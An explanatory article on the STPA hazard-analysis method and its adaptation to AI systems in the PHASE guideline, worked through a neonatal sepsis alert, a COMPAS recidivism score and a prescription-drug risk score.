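# Hazard analysis for AI systems: tracing harms to the people and organisations able to prevent them

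## How systems-theoretic hazard analysis works

In hazard analysis, a branch of safety engineering, people look for ways a system could cause harm before it does. The systems-theoretic kind grew out of work that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began publishing in the early 2000s. In her view, safety is a matter of control. Someone or something has to keep a system within safe limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate.

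The main method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step procedure that Leveson developed with John Thomas, also of MIT. Analysts have applied it to missile defence, military helicopters, ships and much else. In March 2025, SAE International published a formal standard for it, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), which covers uses as different as defence contracts and the upkeep of Google Maps, where the system being controlled consists only of data. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to AI systems in a guideline they named PHASE. They kept STPA's key concepts and four steps, so this section describes the ordinary method first.

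### Following harm back to failed parts

The older methods look for failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the parts of a machine, then works out how each could fail and how that failure would affect the rest. A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The engineer puts the accident at the top and branches down, through AND and OR junctions, to the failures that could cause it. Rismani and colleagues trace this family of methods back to the military technology of the 1940s.

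In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate this way of thinking with a pressurised tank. Moisture corrodes and weakens the metal until the tank bursts at a certain operating pressure and throws fragments at people nearby. An engineer can break this chain of events at any link, for example with a barrier or a stronger tank. If the failure rate for each link is known, the engineer can also combine the rates to calculate the probability of the whole chain. Leveson (2004) grants that such models work well for losses caused by failures of physical components.

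But the arithmetic is valid only if the parts work independently of one another and behave the same on a test bench as in the assembled machine. There also can't be feedback loops among the parts, and their interactions have to be simple enough to examine two parts at a time. These assumptions held well enough for electromechanical machines, but software lets engineers build systems for which they don't.

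NASA's loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is the standard example of a hazard missed in this way. The craft fired its descent engines to land softly, and software had to shut them off as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The same sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. This was normal behaviour, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. Its engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

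*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) goes through the lander's parts one at a time. The legs deployed as planned, their vibration stayed within its design limits, the sensors sent the required signal, and the computer shut down the engines as specified. The lander hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. An engineer checking each component for failures would have found none, because the problem lay in how working components affected one another.

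### STAMP and the control loop

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) sets out the alternative, an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). An accident model is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, and STAMP assumes that they result from inadequate control. A broken part is one form of inadequate control, so the model covers the burst tank as well as the lander. STPA is the method for applying STAMP in advance, and CAST is the method for using it to investigate accidents that have happened.

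Systems-theoretic hazard analysis rests on the claim that safety is a property of the whole system rather than of any single part. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability in isolation, but can't tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it sits in and what the rest of the plant is doing. In practice, reliability and safety also don't always occur together. A chemical plant may make its product very reliably while releasing toxic material, and an operator who ignores the written procedure is unreliable but sometimes prevents an accident by doing so. If the claim is right, no one can certify software as safe by examining the software alone, and engineers have to achieve safety by constraining how the parts of the system interact.

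The vocabulary comes from control theory, and a household thermostat illustrates it. The thermostat is a *controller*, meaning a person, team, organisation or piece of software that constrains the behaviour of something else. The heated room is the *controlled process*. Switching the heater on or off is a *control action*, which is a command, rule or decision that a controller uses to constrain a process. The temperature reading from the sensor is *feedback*. The thermostat also stores the current temperature and the set temperature, and perhaps a rule about how heating moves the room from one towards the other. This is its *process model*, which is whatever a controller assumes about the process it controls. A person's process model is called a mental model.

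A *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. For a thermostat, a loss might be the death of a frail tenant from cold. A *hazard* is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions, such as a room that stays far below a livable temperature. The state is still a hazard on a mild night or when the tenant is away, even though no loss follows.

Suppose somebody puts a lamp next to the sensor. The sensor correctly measures the warm air around it, but the process model now has the wrong temperature for the room, so the heater stays off. No part has failed here either. Thomas interprets the Mars Polar Lander accident in the same way: false feedback that the lander had touched down led to a process model in which it was on the ground, which led the controller to shut down the engines, a control action that was unsafe at that moment. Leveson holds that most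 accidents in which sound parts interact badly come from a mismatch between the process model and the actual state of the process.

Real systems stack such loops. A pilot controls an autopilot, which controls the elevators; an airline constrains the pilot through procedures, and a regulator constrains the airline. Each of these controllers needs a goal, a means of acting, a means of observing and a process model, and at the upper levels the process model may describe people's work. Leveson describes how the United States lost a satellite because of a typing error in a data file for the launch vehicle's attitude control software. The developers had split the testing among themselves, and each thought someone else was testing with the real file, so nobody did. STAMP treats a wrong belief like this as a cause of the accident, just as it treats a wrong sensor reading, so it can include organisations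 in the analysis without a separate theory for them.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson's teaching example is a cover over a high-power source, with an automatic controller that cuts the power when the cover opens, as in a microwave oven. *Engineering a Safer World* divided the analysis into two steps, and the 2018 handbook divides the same work into four.

Step 1 defines the purpose of the analysis by naming the losses, the system boundary and the hazards. The loss for the oven is injury to a person, which an analyst would label L-1. Stakeholders may add any other loss they care about, and the handbook's examples include loss of sensitive information and loss of customer satisfaction. The boundary goes around the parts the designers have some control over: the door, its sensor, the power source, the switch and the controller. Designers can't control whether a child is standing in front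 of the oven, so that lies outside the boundary. The handbook draws the boundary the same way for a nuclear power plant, where engineers can influence a release of radioactive material but not the wind.

The hazard, H-1, is that the oven's power source is live while the door is not fully closed [L-1]. The bracketed label identifies the loss the hazard can lead to, and analysts continue this labelling through all four steps. A broken door sensor does not belong in the list of hazards, because it is one possible cause of H-1, and focusing on one cause this early makes the others easy to miss. Reversing the hazard gives a first safety constraint, a condition the system must meet to prevent the hazard: the power source must be off whenever the door is not fully closed. The wording is deliberately clumsy because, as Leveson points out, "when the door is open" would omit the case where the controller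 has no information about the door's position.

Step 2 is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Controllers with more authority go higher, arrows pointing down are control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback. In the oven's diagram, the user opens and closes the door, the power controller sends power-on and power-off commands, and a sensor reports the door's position to the controller. The diagram shows functions and leaves out wiring. For larger systems, Leveson and Thomas advise starting with a few coarse boxes and adding detail later. They also observe that drawing the diagram can itself expose flaws, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs or a report that goes to someone who can't act on it.

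Beginners find it hard to tell control from influence. A pilot who declares an emergency prompts a response from air traffic control, but the declaration counts as feedback because the pilot has no authority over air traffic control and does not manage the airspace. A downward arrow means only that someone has a channel for giving the command. Analysts consider in step 4 whether anyone follows it.

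In step 3 the analysts examine each control action to identify unsafe control actions, which are those that lead to a hazard in a given context. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give a command that safety requires; it gives a command that causes a hazard; it gives a suitable command too early, too late or out of order; or it stops a continuing command too soon or continues it too long. For the oven, the results fit in a small table.

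| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power off | The door opens and no command comes | No hazard | The door opens and the command comes too late | Not applicable |
| Power on | No hazard | The command comes while the door is open | The command comes before the door has fully closed | Not applicable |

The last column is empty because both commands are momentary. That column would matter for a pilot who has to climb to avoid another aircraft and levels off too soon. The entries marked "no hazard" may still be faults, such as an oven that never switches on, but they injure nobody.

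A well-formed unsafe control action has five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and the link to a hazard. The top left entry becomes "the power controller (source) does not provide (type) the power-off command (control action) when the door opens while the power source is live (context) [H-1] (link)". The context is the most important part because, as Leveson and Thomas remark, engineers would never have built in a command that was unsafe in every context. The context must also state the system's true condition. "When the controller wrongly registers the door as closed" is a cause of the unsafe control action, so it belongs in step 4.

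Each unsafe control action turns around into a constraint on its controller. The oven has four:

1. The power must always be off when the door is open.
2. The controller must give the power-off command within x milliseconds of the door's opening.
3. The controller must never give the power-on command while the door is open.
4. The controller must never give the power-on command until the door has fully closed.

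The x stays open until someone works out how fast is fast enough.

Leveson and Thomas state that the four types are provably complete. This claim covers only the categories, and analysts may still miss contexts in which a command could be dangerous. Thomas has devised a procedure for going through the combinations of conditions systematically, which makes such omissions less likely for a device with as few states as an oven.

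In step 4, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action could occur or why a safe one could fail to take effect. They look for possible causes at each point in the control loop. For example, the controller may not send the power-off command when the door opens because the developers never received the requirement or coded it wrongly. The process model may also wrongly show the door as closed, because the sensor is stuck or its signal is late, or wrongly show the power as already off. In other scenarios, the controller sends the power-off command correctly, but the switch does not receive it, jams, or carries out an "on" and an "off" command in the wrong order.

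Scenarios lead to further, more specific constraints. For example, if the signal from the door sensor goes missing, a controller that keeps the last known value will leave the power on when the door opens. This scenario leads to the constraint that *the controller must provide the power-off command whenever it has no current signal that the door is fully closed.* Anyone who later wonders why the oven cuts out when a sensor wire works loose can follow the labels back from this constraint to the scenario, the unsafe control action, H-1 and L-1.

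The designers may also choose a design that needs less control. If the circuit runs through the door, opening the door breaks the circuit, without relying on a sensor that could stick or a command that could be lost. Leveson describes this design as "simple and foolproof" and notes that replacing it with a sensor and an active controller adds many new ways to fail. Designers still often have good reasons to prefer active control, such as flexibility and the ability to operate over long distances.

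### Why STPA assigns no probabilities

At the end of the four steps, the analysts have a list of ways in which the oven could injure someone. STPA does not assign probabilities to them. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method, so an unsafe control action stays on the list even if a backup device should catch it, because in the worst case the backup does not work.

Their reason is that nobody can honestly put a probability on much of what goes wrong in modern systems. A failure rate makes sense for a part that wears out at random and has a track record. Software does not wear out, and it does what its design makes it do every time. People do not fail at random either, and a new design has no track record. Leveson adds in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) that even an unchanged system drifts, because people come to use it differently and its surroundings change.

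Multiplying small probabilities introduces another error when the events share a cause. In the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, the vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts, refrigeration unit and various instruments were all out of operation at once. An analyst who treated these as independent failures would have judged the combination too unlikely to consider. Leveson attributes the outages to engineering and management decisions that had common causes.

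Leveson's most telling case is a relief valve in a US Air Force system, which had a second valve as a backup. An operator commanded the main valve to open, and the indicator lights showed it open, but it was shut. The operator therefore did not open the backup, and the system exploded. The designers had wired the lights to show only that power had reached the valve, not whether it was open. An extensive probabilistic assessment had correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail together, but it left out the possibility of a design error in the wiring. Leveson writes that if engineers knew enough about design flaws to measure them, "it would be better to fix them than to try to measure them."

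The case is strong against treating a calculated figure as the whole risk, but weaker against estimating risk at all. An STPA team could have overlooked the wiring too, and Leveson accepts that engineers can compute how much redundancy helps against critical hardware failures. Some of her further evidence comes from her own projects, and she describes it as anecdotal. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the hardware was duplicated and the software rigorously developed. Duplicate hardware protects against wear but not against design mistakes, and her group's STPA found realistic and fairly likely ways for the loss to happen.

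Organisations commonly set priorities by placing each risk on a grid of severity against likelihood, known as a risk matrix. STPA supplies the severity, because every entry traces back to a loss that stakeholders can rank, but it does not supply the likelihood. If a stuck sensor and a jammed switch lead to the same injury from the oven, STPA does not help a maker with money to fix only one of them choose between them. The maker also cannot use STPA to show a regulator that the yearly risk is below some ceiling, or to compare oven models on expected injuries.

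Leveson proposes instead to rank scenarios by the strength of the controls available against them. The best rank goes to causes that designers can eliminate, the next to those they can make rarer or control through design, and the third to those that someone can detect and deal with when they occur. The lowest rank goes to causes that only training and written procedures can address. On this scale, running the oven's circuit through its door would rank at or near the top, and a warning in the manual at the bottom. She concedes that this assumes stronger controls make the hazard less likely, but argues that it is better than using old failure rates or inventing numbers. That seems fair up to a point, but the ranking measures how good the remedies are. A cause that arises every day gets the same rank as one that arises once a century if training is the only remedy for both. There is still demand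 for some estimate of risk, and MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) lists an appendix on STPA and risk estimation among the contents of the new standard.

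## Applying the analysis to an AI system: a sepsis alert for newborns

An AI system gets much of its behaviour from data, whereas the controller in a microwave oven follows a rule that an engineer wrote. The people who collect the data, train the model and use the result may hardly know one another. To find out whether STPA still works under these conditions, Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon tried it on three real projects. They turned what they learned into PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for product managers, machine-learning engineers and others who build AI systems but have no training in system safety.

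Researchers had applied STPA to machine learning before that. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) applied it to two systems, one of them a risk score for prescription drug abuse, to see whether it would reveal social and ethical problems. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon, 2023) tried STPA and FMEA on text-to-image models and found that both methods could uncover social and ethical hazards.

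PHASE builds on that text-to-image case, in which artists use the models to draw storyboards for videos, and adds two medical ones. One is an alert that a Dutch hospital was developing to warn physicians of sepsis in preterm infants. The other is a program from a Canadian research project that learns by trial and reward how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, without anyone approving each dose. The cases differ in the type of model and in how much a person must do between the model's output and its effect.

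The cases also differ in how much information the analysts had. For the storyboards, Rismani held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. For the insulin program, the analysts met regularly with two researchers over half a year. The sepsis analysis relies on published articles and conversations with two of the people who built the alert. In each case, Rismani worked through the four steps and compared the results with the literature and with experts' views. The team then wrote down its interpretation of each step, taught this first version to graduate students in an ethics course, and revised it.

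### Drawing boundaries around processes

PHASE adjusts STPA most in step 1, when setting the system boundary, because designers control some aspects of a trained model more than others. The developers of the sepsis alert could choose which infants and measurements to include, which learning method to use and how to test the result. They did not choose how much weight the model would give each measurement, because training sets that from the data. Developers who dislike the outcome usually change the data or the method and train again. With a large image model, they often can't even describe what it has learned.

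Rismani and colleagues draw boundaries around the processes of preparing a dataset, developing and evaluating a model, and using the finished system. A boundary around the model alone would include the part that developers control least and leave out most of their decisions. The choice of boundary also depends on how much the analyst knows about each part and what existing rules require the analysis to cover.

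Few analysts had done this before. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learning components, mostly vehicles, ships and robots. All 31 modelled the system in operation, but only two also modelled its development. Qi, Dong and colleagues object that when a trained model misbehaves, the cause may be in the data collection, the training or the design of the model, where an analyst who looks only at operation will not find it. By contrast, watching a conventional machine in operation usually gives enough information to find out why it misbehaves.

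The other adjustments are smaller:

- In step 1, the list of losses extends beyond death and injury to social harms such as loss of privacy. Rismani and colleagues recommend four to six losses, ten at most, and two to six hazards for each boundary.
- In step 2, the boxes of the control structure may hold teams and datasets as well as machines. Sideways arrows show information that passes between collaborators without constraining either of them. A first diagram should have no more than four or five control actions.
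- In step 3, the type "given" becomes "given, or given incorrectly", which suits a model whose output can be wrong by degrees. Analysts also have to describe the context with more care, because a model's output may vary from one occasion to the next and change over time.
- Step 4 stays almost the same. Each unsafe control action usually yields between two and five loss scenarios.

The guideline ends there and does not cover turning scenarios into safety requirements. Anyone who wants the constraints that ordinary STPA produces will need the STPA handbook.

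### The alert and what it could cost

Sepsis is a severe, disordered immune reaction, most often to an infection. In the late-onset form, which begins after the first week of life, the infection comes from bacteria in the infant's surroundings. *A machine learning system enables just-in-time risk-stratified sepsis evaluations* estimates that sepsis of all kinds occurs in 11 to 32 per cent of intensive-care stays among newborns of very low birth weight. The signs of sepsis look much like the ordinary problems of being born early. A physician can do harm by waiting to treat, because infants who get antibiotics quickly tend to do better. Treating can also do harm, because needless antibiotics disturb the gut bacteria, raise the risk of chronic disease later in life and add to antibiotic resistance.

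Van den Berg, Medina and colleagues (*Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model*, 2023) built the alert from the records of infants born at 32 weeks or earlier and admitted between 2008 and 2019. They matched 292 infants who had developed late-onset sepsis to 1,497 who had not. The model used features of heart rate and blood oxygen that monitors had recorded every minute. At the time a physician first suspected sepsis, the model scored 0.73 on a common measure of discrimination. This means that it gives a randomly chosen infant with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen infant without it 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

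Rismani and colleagues describe the model as a linear regression, but the original study compared three techniques, and its main result is for logistic regression. The slip hardly affects the hazard analysis, because both techniques multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Logistic regression then converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1, and the alert sounds when that probability passes a threshold.

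The paper and its supplement also disagree about the losses. The paper's own table has four, while the supplement, which contains the detailed analysis, has five. The hazards in the supplement refer to the longer list, so the analysis below uses that one:

- L-1: death or injury of an infant
- L-2: loss of time
- L-3: loss of reputation or credibility for the physicians and the hospital
- L-4: loss of patient privacy
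- L-5: loss of quality, in the care or in the technology

### The data and the model

Rismani carried out a separate analysis for each of three boundaries. The numbering of the hazards starts again each time.

| Boundary | Controllers | What they control | Hazards | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and processing | Data collection team, hospital database manager, data processing team | The collected data and the training dataset | 5 | 9 |
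| Model development and evaluation | Data scientist or development team | Choice of model, tuning, simulation of the alarms | 5 | 12 |
| Clinical use | Physician, and the alert if its use is mandatory | Laboratory tests, diagnosis and treatment; the physician, if the alert is mandatory | 3 | 12 |

Inside the data boundary, every controller is a person or a team. Two control actions pass between the data collection team and the database manager, and two more between the data processing team and the collected data. On this project, the same people made up both teams. The hazards are training datasets that breach privacy rules, have a poor balance of sick and healthy infants, contain wrong labels, are too small, or include features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis.

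The last hazard, H-4, is the least obvious, and it shows how a choice about data can injure a child. Suppose the dataset includes a record of whether somebody ordered an infection test. A model that uses this record looks excellent on past data, because physicians order the test when they are worried about sepsis and are often right. On the ward, however, the record appears only once a physician is already worried, so the alarm comes too late to be of much use as an early warning.

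In the five-part form of STPA, the unsafe control action reads: "the data processing team (source) provides (type) a selection of features (control action) that includes a variable staff record only after they suspect sepsis (context) [H-4] (link)". H-4 leads to L-1, because physicians who rely on the alert may treat the infant too late. In one loss scenario for this boundary, the team selects such a variable because it did not talk to physicians about which data to collect and how to process them. An STPA analyst would add a constraint, for example that *the data processing team must not use a variable until a physician has confirmed that staff record it whether or not they suspect sepsis.* Van den Berg's team took care to leave out variables that indicated an existing suspicion.

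Wrong labels are harder to avoid. The researchers counted an infant as having sepsis if a blood culture was positive, and used the time of the culture as a stand-in for when the illness began. An infant who was ill for hours before anybody drew blood would get a label that is hours late, and the model would learn from that label.

The control structure for this boundary has no box for physicians or for whoever enforces the hospital's privacy rules, even though one of the scenarios is a failure to consult physicians and one of the hazards is a breach of privacy. An analyst can still record both, but the team that made the mistake is the only party in the diagram to which the resulting constraints could apply.

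Physicians do appear in the diagram for model development, where a sideways arrow joins them to the data scientist to show that they advise but do not constrain. The data scientist controls the choice of model, its tuning, and the longitudinal simulation, Rismani's term for replaying the infants' whole hospital stays to see when the alarm would have sounded. One hazard at this stage is a model that performs badly, another is a model that nobody can interpret, and the rest concern inadequate evaluation.

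In one loss scenario, the team makes the reasonable technical choice to tune the model for overall accuracy but neglects what matters to a clinician. A model that never raised an alarm would miss every case of sepsis, yet it would be correct for about 84 per cent of the infants in the Dutch study, because that share did not have sepsis. In another scenario, the developers simulate the alarms with tidier data than a ward produces, or assume that physicians will respond in a particular way.

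van den Berg and colleagues did run such a simulation, with a fresh prediction every hour. The alert detected at least 47 per cent of the sepsis cases before a physician had suspected anything, while staying within three alarms a day, the limit they set to avoid alarm fatigue. This is much closer to what a ward needs to know than a score of 0.73. But a replay of old records can show only when the alarm would have sounded. It cannot show how a physician would have reacted.

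### When the alert advises and when it commands

The hazards in clinical use are that the physician misunderstands the alert's output (H-1), wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics (H-2), or diagnoses sepsis too late (H-3). Under the handbook's rule, H-1 should not be in the list, because a misunderstanding is a faulty mental model. That is one possible cause of the other two hazards, and causes belong in step 4.

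Rismani and colleagues drew two control structures for this boundary, because the order of control depends on whether the hospital requires physicians to use the alert. If physicians are free to ignore it, the physician sits at the top and has two control actions: ordering a blood culture from the laboratory, and diagnosing and treating the infant. The alarm is then feedback, like a thermometer reading. If the hospital requires physicians to use the alert, the alert sits above the physician and its alarm becomes a control action, even though the software is the same.

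The same event therefore turns up in different places. Take an infant who is developing sepsis while the alert stays silent:

| | Alert optional | Alert mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | L-1: death or injury of the infant | L-1: death or injury of the infant |
| Hazard | H-3: the physician diagnoses sepsis too late | H-3: the physician diagnoses sepsis too late |
| Unsafe control action | The physician does not order a blood culture when the infant is developing sepsis | The alert does not give a high-risk alarm when the infant is developing sepsis |
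| Loss scenario | No alarm came, and the physician took the silence to mean that the risk was low | The developers set a high threshold to limit the number of alarms, and the infant's score stayed below it |
| Constraint | The physician must assess the infant's need for a blood culture even when no alarm has come | The alert must sound within a stated time in a stated share of sepsis cases |

If the alert is optional, the analyst finds a missed alarm in step 4, as a cause, by asking why the physician did not act. If the alert is mandatory, a missed alarm is itself an unsafe control action, and the analyst finds it in step 3 by going through the list of commands. PHASE's twelve unsafe control actions for clinical use cover the alarm and the physician's two actions. The ones for the alarm apply only if the alert is mandatory, while the rest apply in both versions. An alarm can be missing, false,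 late or too frequent, and an analyst who hurried through step 4 for an optional alert could overlook all four problems.

Optional alerts seem to be the more familiar case in health care. *STPA Applied to Health Information Systems* (2025) classes alerts as information, along with a patient's status and history. In one of its examples, an alert that does not sound in time is traced to an update of the rule logic, and that update is itself a control action by a person.

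In STPA, a downward arrow represents authority, and the alert has authority over a physician only if the hospital gives it. The hospital's management decides whether physicians must act on the alert, and the alert applies that rule case by case. PHASE's diagram includes the physician, the laboratory, the patient and the alert, but omits management, the one party that can make this decision. Adding management would give the analyst another control action to examine. For instance, making the alert mandatory would be unsafe if nobody had yet measured how often its alarms were false.

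The rule may also be unclear. An alert can be officially optional but close to mandatory in practice if physicians who override it have to justify the decision afterwards. An analyst would have to ask the staff how they treat the alert before choosing a diagram, and staff on different shifts might answer differently.

At the time of the analysis, neither version existed. The alert was running in shadow mode, making predictions for research that physicians did not use in their diagnoses. A control structure for shadow mode would have no arrow of either kind from the alert to the physician, and the alert could not save or harm an infant. The entries for clinical use are forecasts from a simulated setting. Forecasts are appropriate for a hazard analysis at this stage, but nobody had yet compared these with events on a ward.

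### Three kinds of unsafe control action

Across the three projects, Rismani and colleagues found three kinds of unsafe control actions. The most common was a malfunction of the controller, such as an insulin pump that does not release the right amount or a sepsis alert that gives a wrong alarm. Others came from poor design decisions or misuse, such as choosing a feature that already reflects the physician's suspicion of sepsis. The rest came from poor communication or coordination, as when the developers of an image model receive the wrong safety requirements, or receive the right ones too late to meet them before launch.

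PHASE's three kinds describe why a command went wrong, whereas STPA's four types describe how it went wrong. A missed alarm is always a command that was not given, but it could belong to any of the three kinds. The monitor may have lost its signal, the developers may have set the threshold badly, or the developers and the physicians may never have agreed on how many misses were tolerable. Strictly, PHASE's kinds classify causes, so they belong with the loss scenarios. Engineers who would otherwise look only for malfunctions, such as the lost signal, can still use them as a reminder to ask about the threshold and the agreement.

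"Malfunction" is also an awkward word for a trained model. In the Dutch simulation, as many as 53 per cent of the infants with sepsis may have had no alarm before a physician suspected the illness. Yet nothing had broken, and the model was performing as well as it could on the data it had, within the limit its developers had set on alarms. The Mars Polar Lander's parts also worked as specified, but a better specification would have removed that problem and would not remove this one.

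### Whether a learned component fits a control diagram

An engineer might object that a trained model does not belong in a control diagram. Unlike a thermostat, which switches at the set temperature every time, a trained model is sometimes wrong, and its developers may not be able to say why.

Unpredictability alone is a weak reason to leave the alert out of the control structure, because control structures have always included people, whose behaviour is also hard to predict. The alert also has the parts of a controller: a purpose, an alarm through which it acts, monitors through which it observes, and a process model in the learned weights that link heart rate and oxygen to sepsis. An analyst can describe a failure to sound the alarm when an infant is falling ill without knowing how often it happens. Of the papers that Qi and colleagues surveyed, 14 used STPA without modification. This shows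 that analysts can fill in the diagram for such systems, but not that they found the hazards that mattered.

A more serious difficulty arises in step 4, where the analyst has to identify the assumptions the controller relies on and how they could be wrong. The analyst can do this for the sepsis alert because logistic regression has weights that a person can read, and medical experts who reviewed how much each feature contributed to the predictions judged the algorithm clinically relevant. For a large image model, the analyst may only be able to write that it has learned something wrong.

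PHASE deals with this by directing analysts to the people who chose the data and the tests. DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA by Qi and colleagues, also covers the inside of the model. It adds control loops for each stage of development and divides a neural network into its layers, so that an analyst can look for a cause in a particular layer. Qi and colleagues tried it on a learned emergency braking system for cars and compared the result with an earlier STPA of such a system. They mainly compared how much the control structures included, reasoning that more control actions may lead to more hazards found. That is plausible, but a longer list of hazards is not necessarily better, and knowing which layer an error came from does not explain what the layer has learned.

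The objection is strongest for writing constraints. The oven's constraints said "always" and "never", and a competent engineer could meet them. No one can build a sepsis alert that always sounds for a sick infant and never for a healthy one, because lowering the threshold to catch more cases also produces more false alarms. A usable constraint on the alert therefore has to include a rate, as the one in the table above does, and STPA provides no way to choose it.

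*Continuous prediction and clinical alarm management of late onset sepsis* reports that a different sepsis model caught 71.6 per cent of cases, but only 9.9 per cent of its alarms were correct, and it produced an average of 1.15 alarms per patient per day. On a ward with 20 such infants, that would come to 23 alarms a day, of which about two would be correct. Analysts can use STPA to identify both missed cases and tired physicians who have stopped paying attention to alarms, but not to decide how much of one problem to accept in order to reduce the other.

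Even counting the false alarms takes judgement. *Clinical correlates of a high cardiorespiratory risk score* examined 111 occasions on which another warning score for newborns rose sharply. Suspected or confirmed infection accounted for 52 per cent of them, but 77 per cent were close in time to a clinically significant event, such as a worsening of the infant's breathing. So were 50 per cent of the comparison times, which makes the score less impressive. An alarm for an infant with failing lungs but no infection is useful if it leads the physician to examine the child, but unsafe if it leads the physician to give antibiotics.

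The analyst can shift some of the burden from the alert to the physician by adding a constraint such as *the physician must examine the infant before prescribing antibiotics in response to an alarm.* Physicians might not follow this constraint on a busy night after repeated false alarms, and running the model in shadow mode provides no evidence of whether they would.

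## How social harms and social causes enter the analysis

A physician who ignores an alarm on a busy night, after a week of false ones, is a social cause of a physical harm. If a software bug exposes the infants' records, the cause is technical and the harm, a loss of privacy, is social. Rismani and colleagues use "social factors" to mean both social causes and social harms, and count the explicit treatment of these factors among the main benefits of PHASE.

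It helps to distinguish social harms from social causes because they enter the analysis at different points. Social harms enter in step 1 as losses, while social causes enter later as people and teams in the control structure, as commands they give badly or not at all, and as explanations of why this happens.

### Social harms as losses

STPA already lets stakeholders name social harms as losses, but most analysts have used it for aircraft, power plants and other systems where people agree on what counts as an accident. There is no such agreement about AI systems, so PHASE gives analysts more help with the list. Rismani and colleagues sort losses into three classes:

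| Class | What it covers | Examples from the three projects |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Death, injury, and damage to property or the environment | Death or injury of an infant or a diabetic patient |
| Performance-related | A system that does not perform as expected, or a loss of money or reputation | Lost time in the hospital; poor image quality in a storyboard |
| Sociotechnical | Other harms to people and groups | Loss of an infant's privacy, a diabetic patient's autonomy or an artist's creativity |

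An analyst starts by identifying the stakeholders and what they value. In the storyboard case, artists said they valued creativity, their reputation, and tools that many kinds of artist could use. Developers mentioned efficiency, image quality and their company's reputation. The six losses in that case are largely losses of the things these two groups value.

According to the guideline, some losses of value are not problems, and the analyst decides which values should become losses in the analysis. For the insulin program, the analysts recorded that a patient's physician cares about the patient's health and wants to maximise income. A physician who earns less because patients need fewer visits has lost something of value, but few people would call that a harm to prevent.

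For the sociotechnical class, the guideline sends analysts to an existing taxonomy. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 pieces of computing research and sorted the harms into five categories. The drug-misuse risk score in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, which American doctors and pharmacists consult before they supply certain medicines, illustrates the first three:

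- **Representational harm** reinforces the low standing of a social group. An undeserved high score may brand a patient as a drug-seeker.
- **Allocative harm** is an unfair distribution of opportunities or resources. One patient may get less treatment than another with the same condition.
- **Quality-of-service harm** falls on people for whom the system works worse. A patient may face intrusive questions, or have to try several pharmacies.
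- **Interpersonal harm** affects people's relations with others and their control over their own lives. PHASE puts loss of privacy here.
- **Societal harm** affects institutions or whole communities, as when the public loses confidence in the courts.

The labels in PHASE are loose enough that a physician's loss of credibility counts as performance-related and a judge's as an interpersonal harm. This matters little, because each hazard links to particular losses and the later steps treat all the classes alike. The classes and categories are useful mainly as prompts for an analyst who would otherwise consider only death and injury.

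### A worked example: the COMPAS score

The running example in the guideline is COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Rismani and colleagues give it four losses:

- L1: loss of Northpointe's reputation
- L2: loss of justice
- L3: loss of the judge's credibility
- L4: loss of privacy

The analysis draws separate boundaries around the judge's use of the score, the preparation of the data and the development of the model. One hazard within the data boundary is that the data do not cover specific racial groups [L2, L3]. Within the model boundary, the developers may not understand how the model makes its predictions [L1, L2]. The analysis thus traces a harm as broad as injustice to conditions that somebody can check.

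The example also follows an unsafe control action to its causes. The judge enters wrong information into the program, perhaps because the judge does not know which data it needs. In another scenario, the program gives no feedback on the quality of the entries and simply returns a score. An analyst could turn this into a constraint: *the program must report missing or implausible entries before it shows a score.*

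The judge's wrong entry leads to the hazard that the judge misuses the system, but this is the only hazard in the example with no link to a loss. Readers have to infer how the wrong entry leads to a loss of justice.

### A drug score and a police search

A team of five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert analysed the drug score for *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*. They had no access to the software or its data, so they worked from manuals, pharmacy procedures, legal documents and published research.

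They began with more than thirty losses and reduced them to five groups: death and injury, unequal treatment, social and economic harm, worse healthcare, and, less obviously, the system driving patients to crime or unsafe treatment.

That fifth group relates to the team's main finding. US states adopted such scores to prevent addiction and overdose deaths, but the scores are designed to minimise drug diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs, and the two goals can conflict. If a patient in severe pain gets too high a score, a pharmacist may refuse to serve them and a doctor may stop treating them. The patient may then give up on the medical system and buy drugs illegally, with nobody to check the dose.

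Doctors have a reason to behave this way because the system also adds up the scores of each doctor's patients, and a doctor can protect that total by turning away people who need the drugs. Nationally, diversion and prescribing fell while overdose deaths rose. These trends fit the team's account but do not establish that the scores caused any of the deaths.

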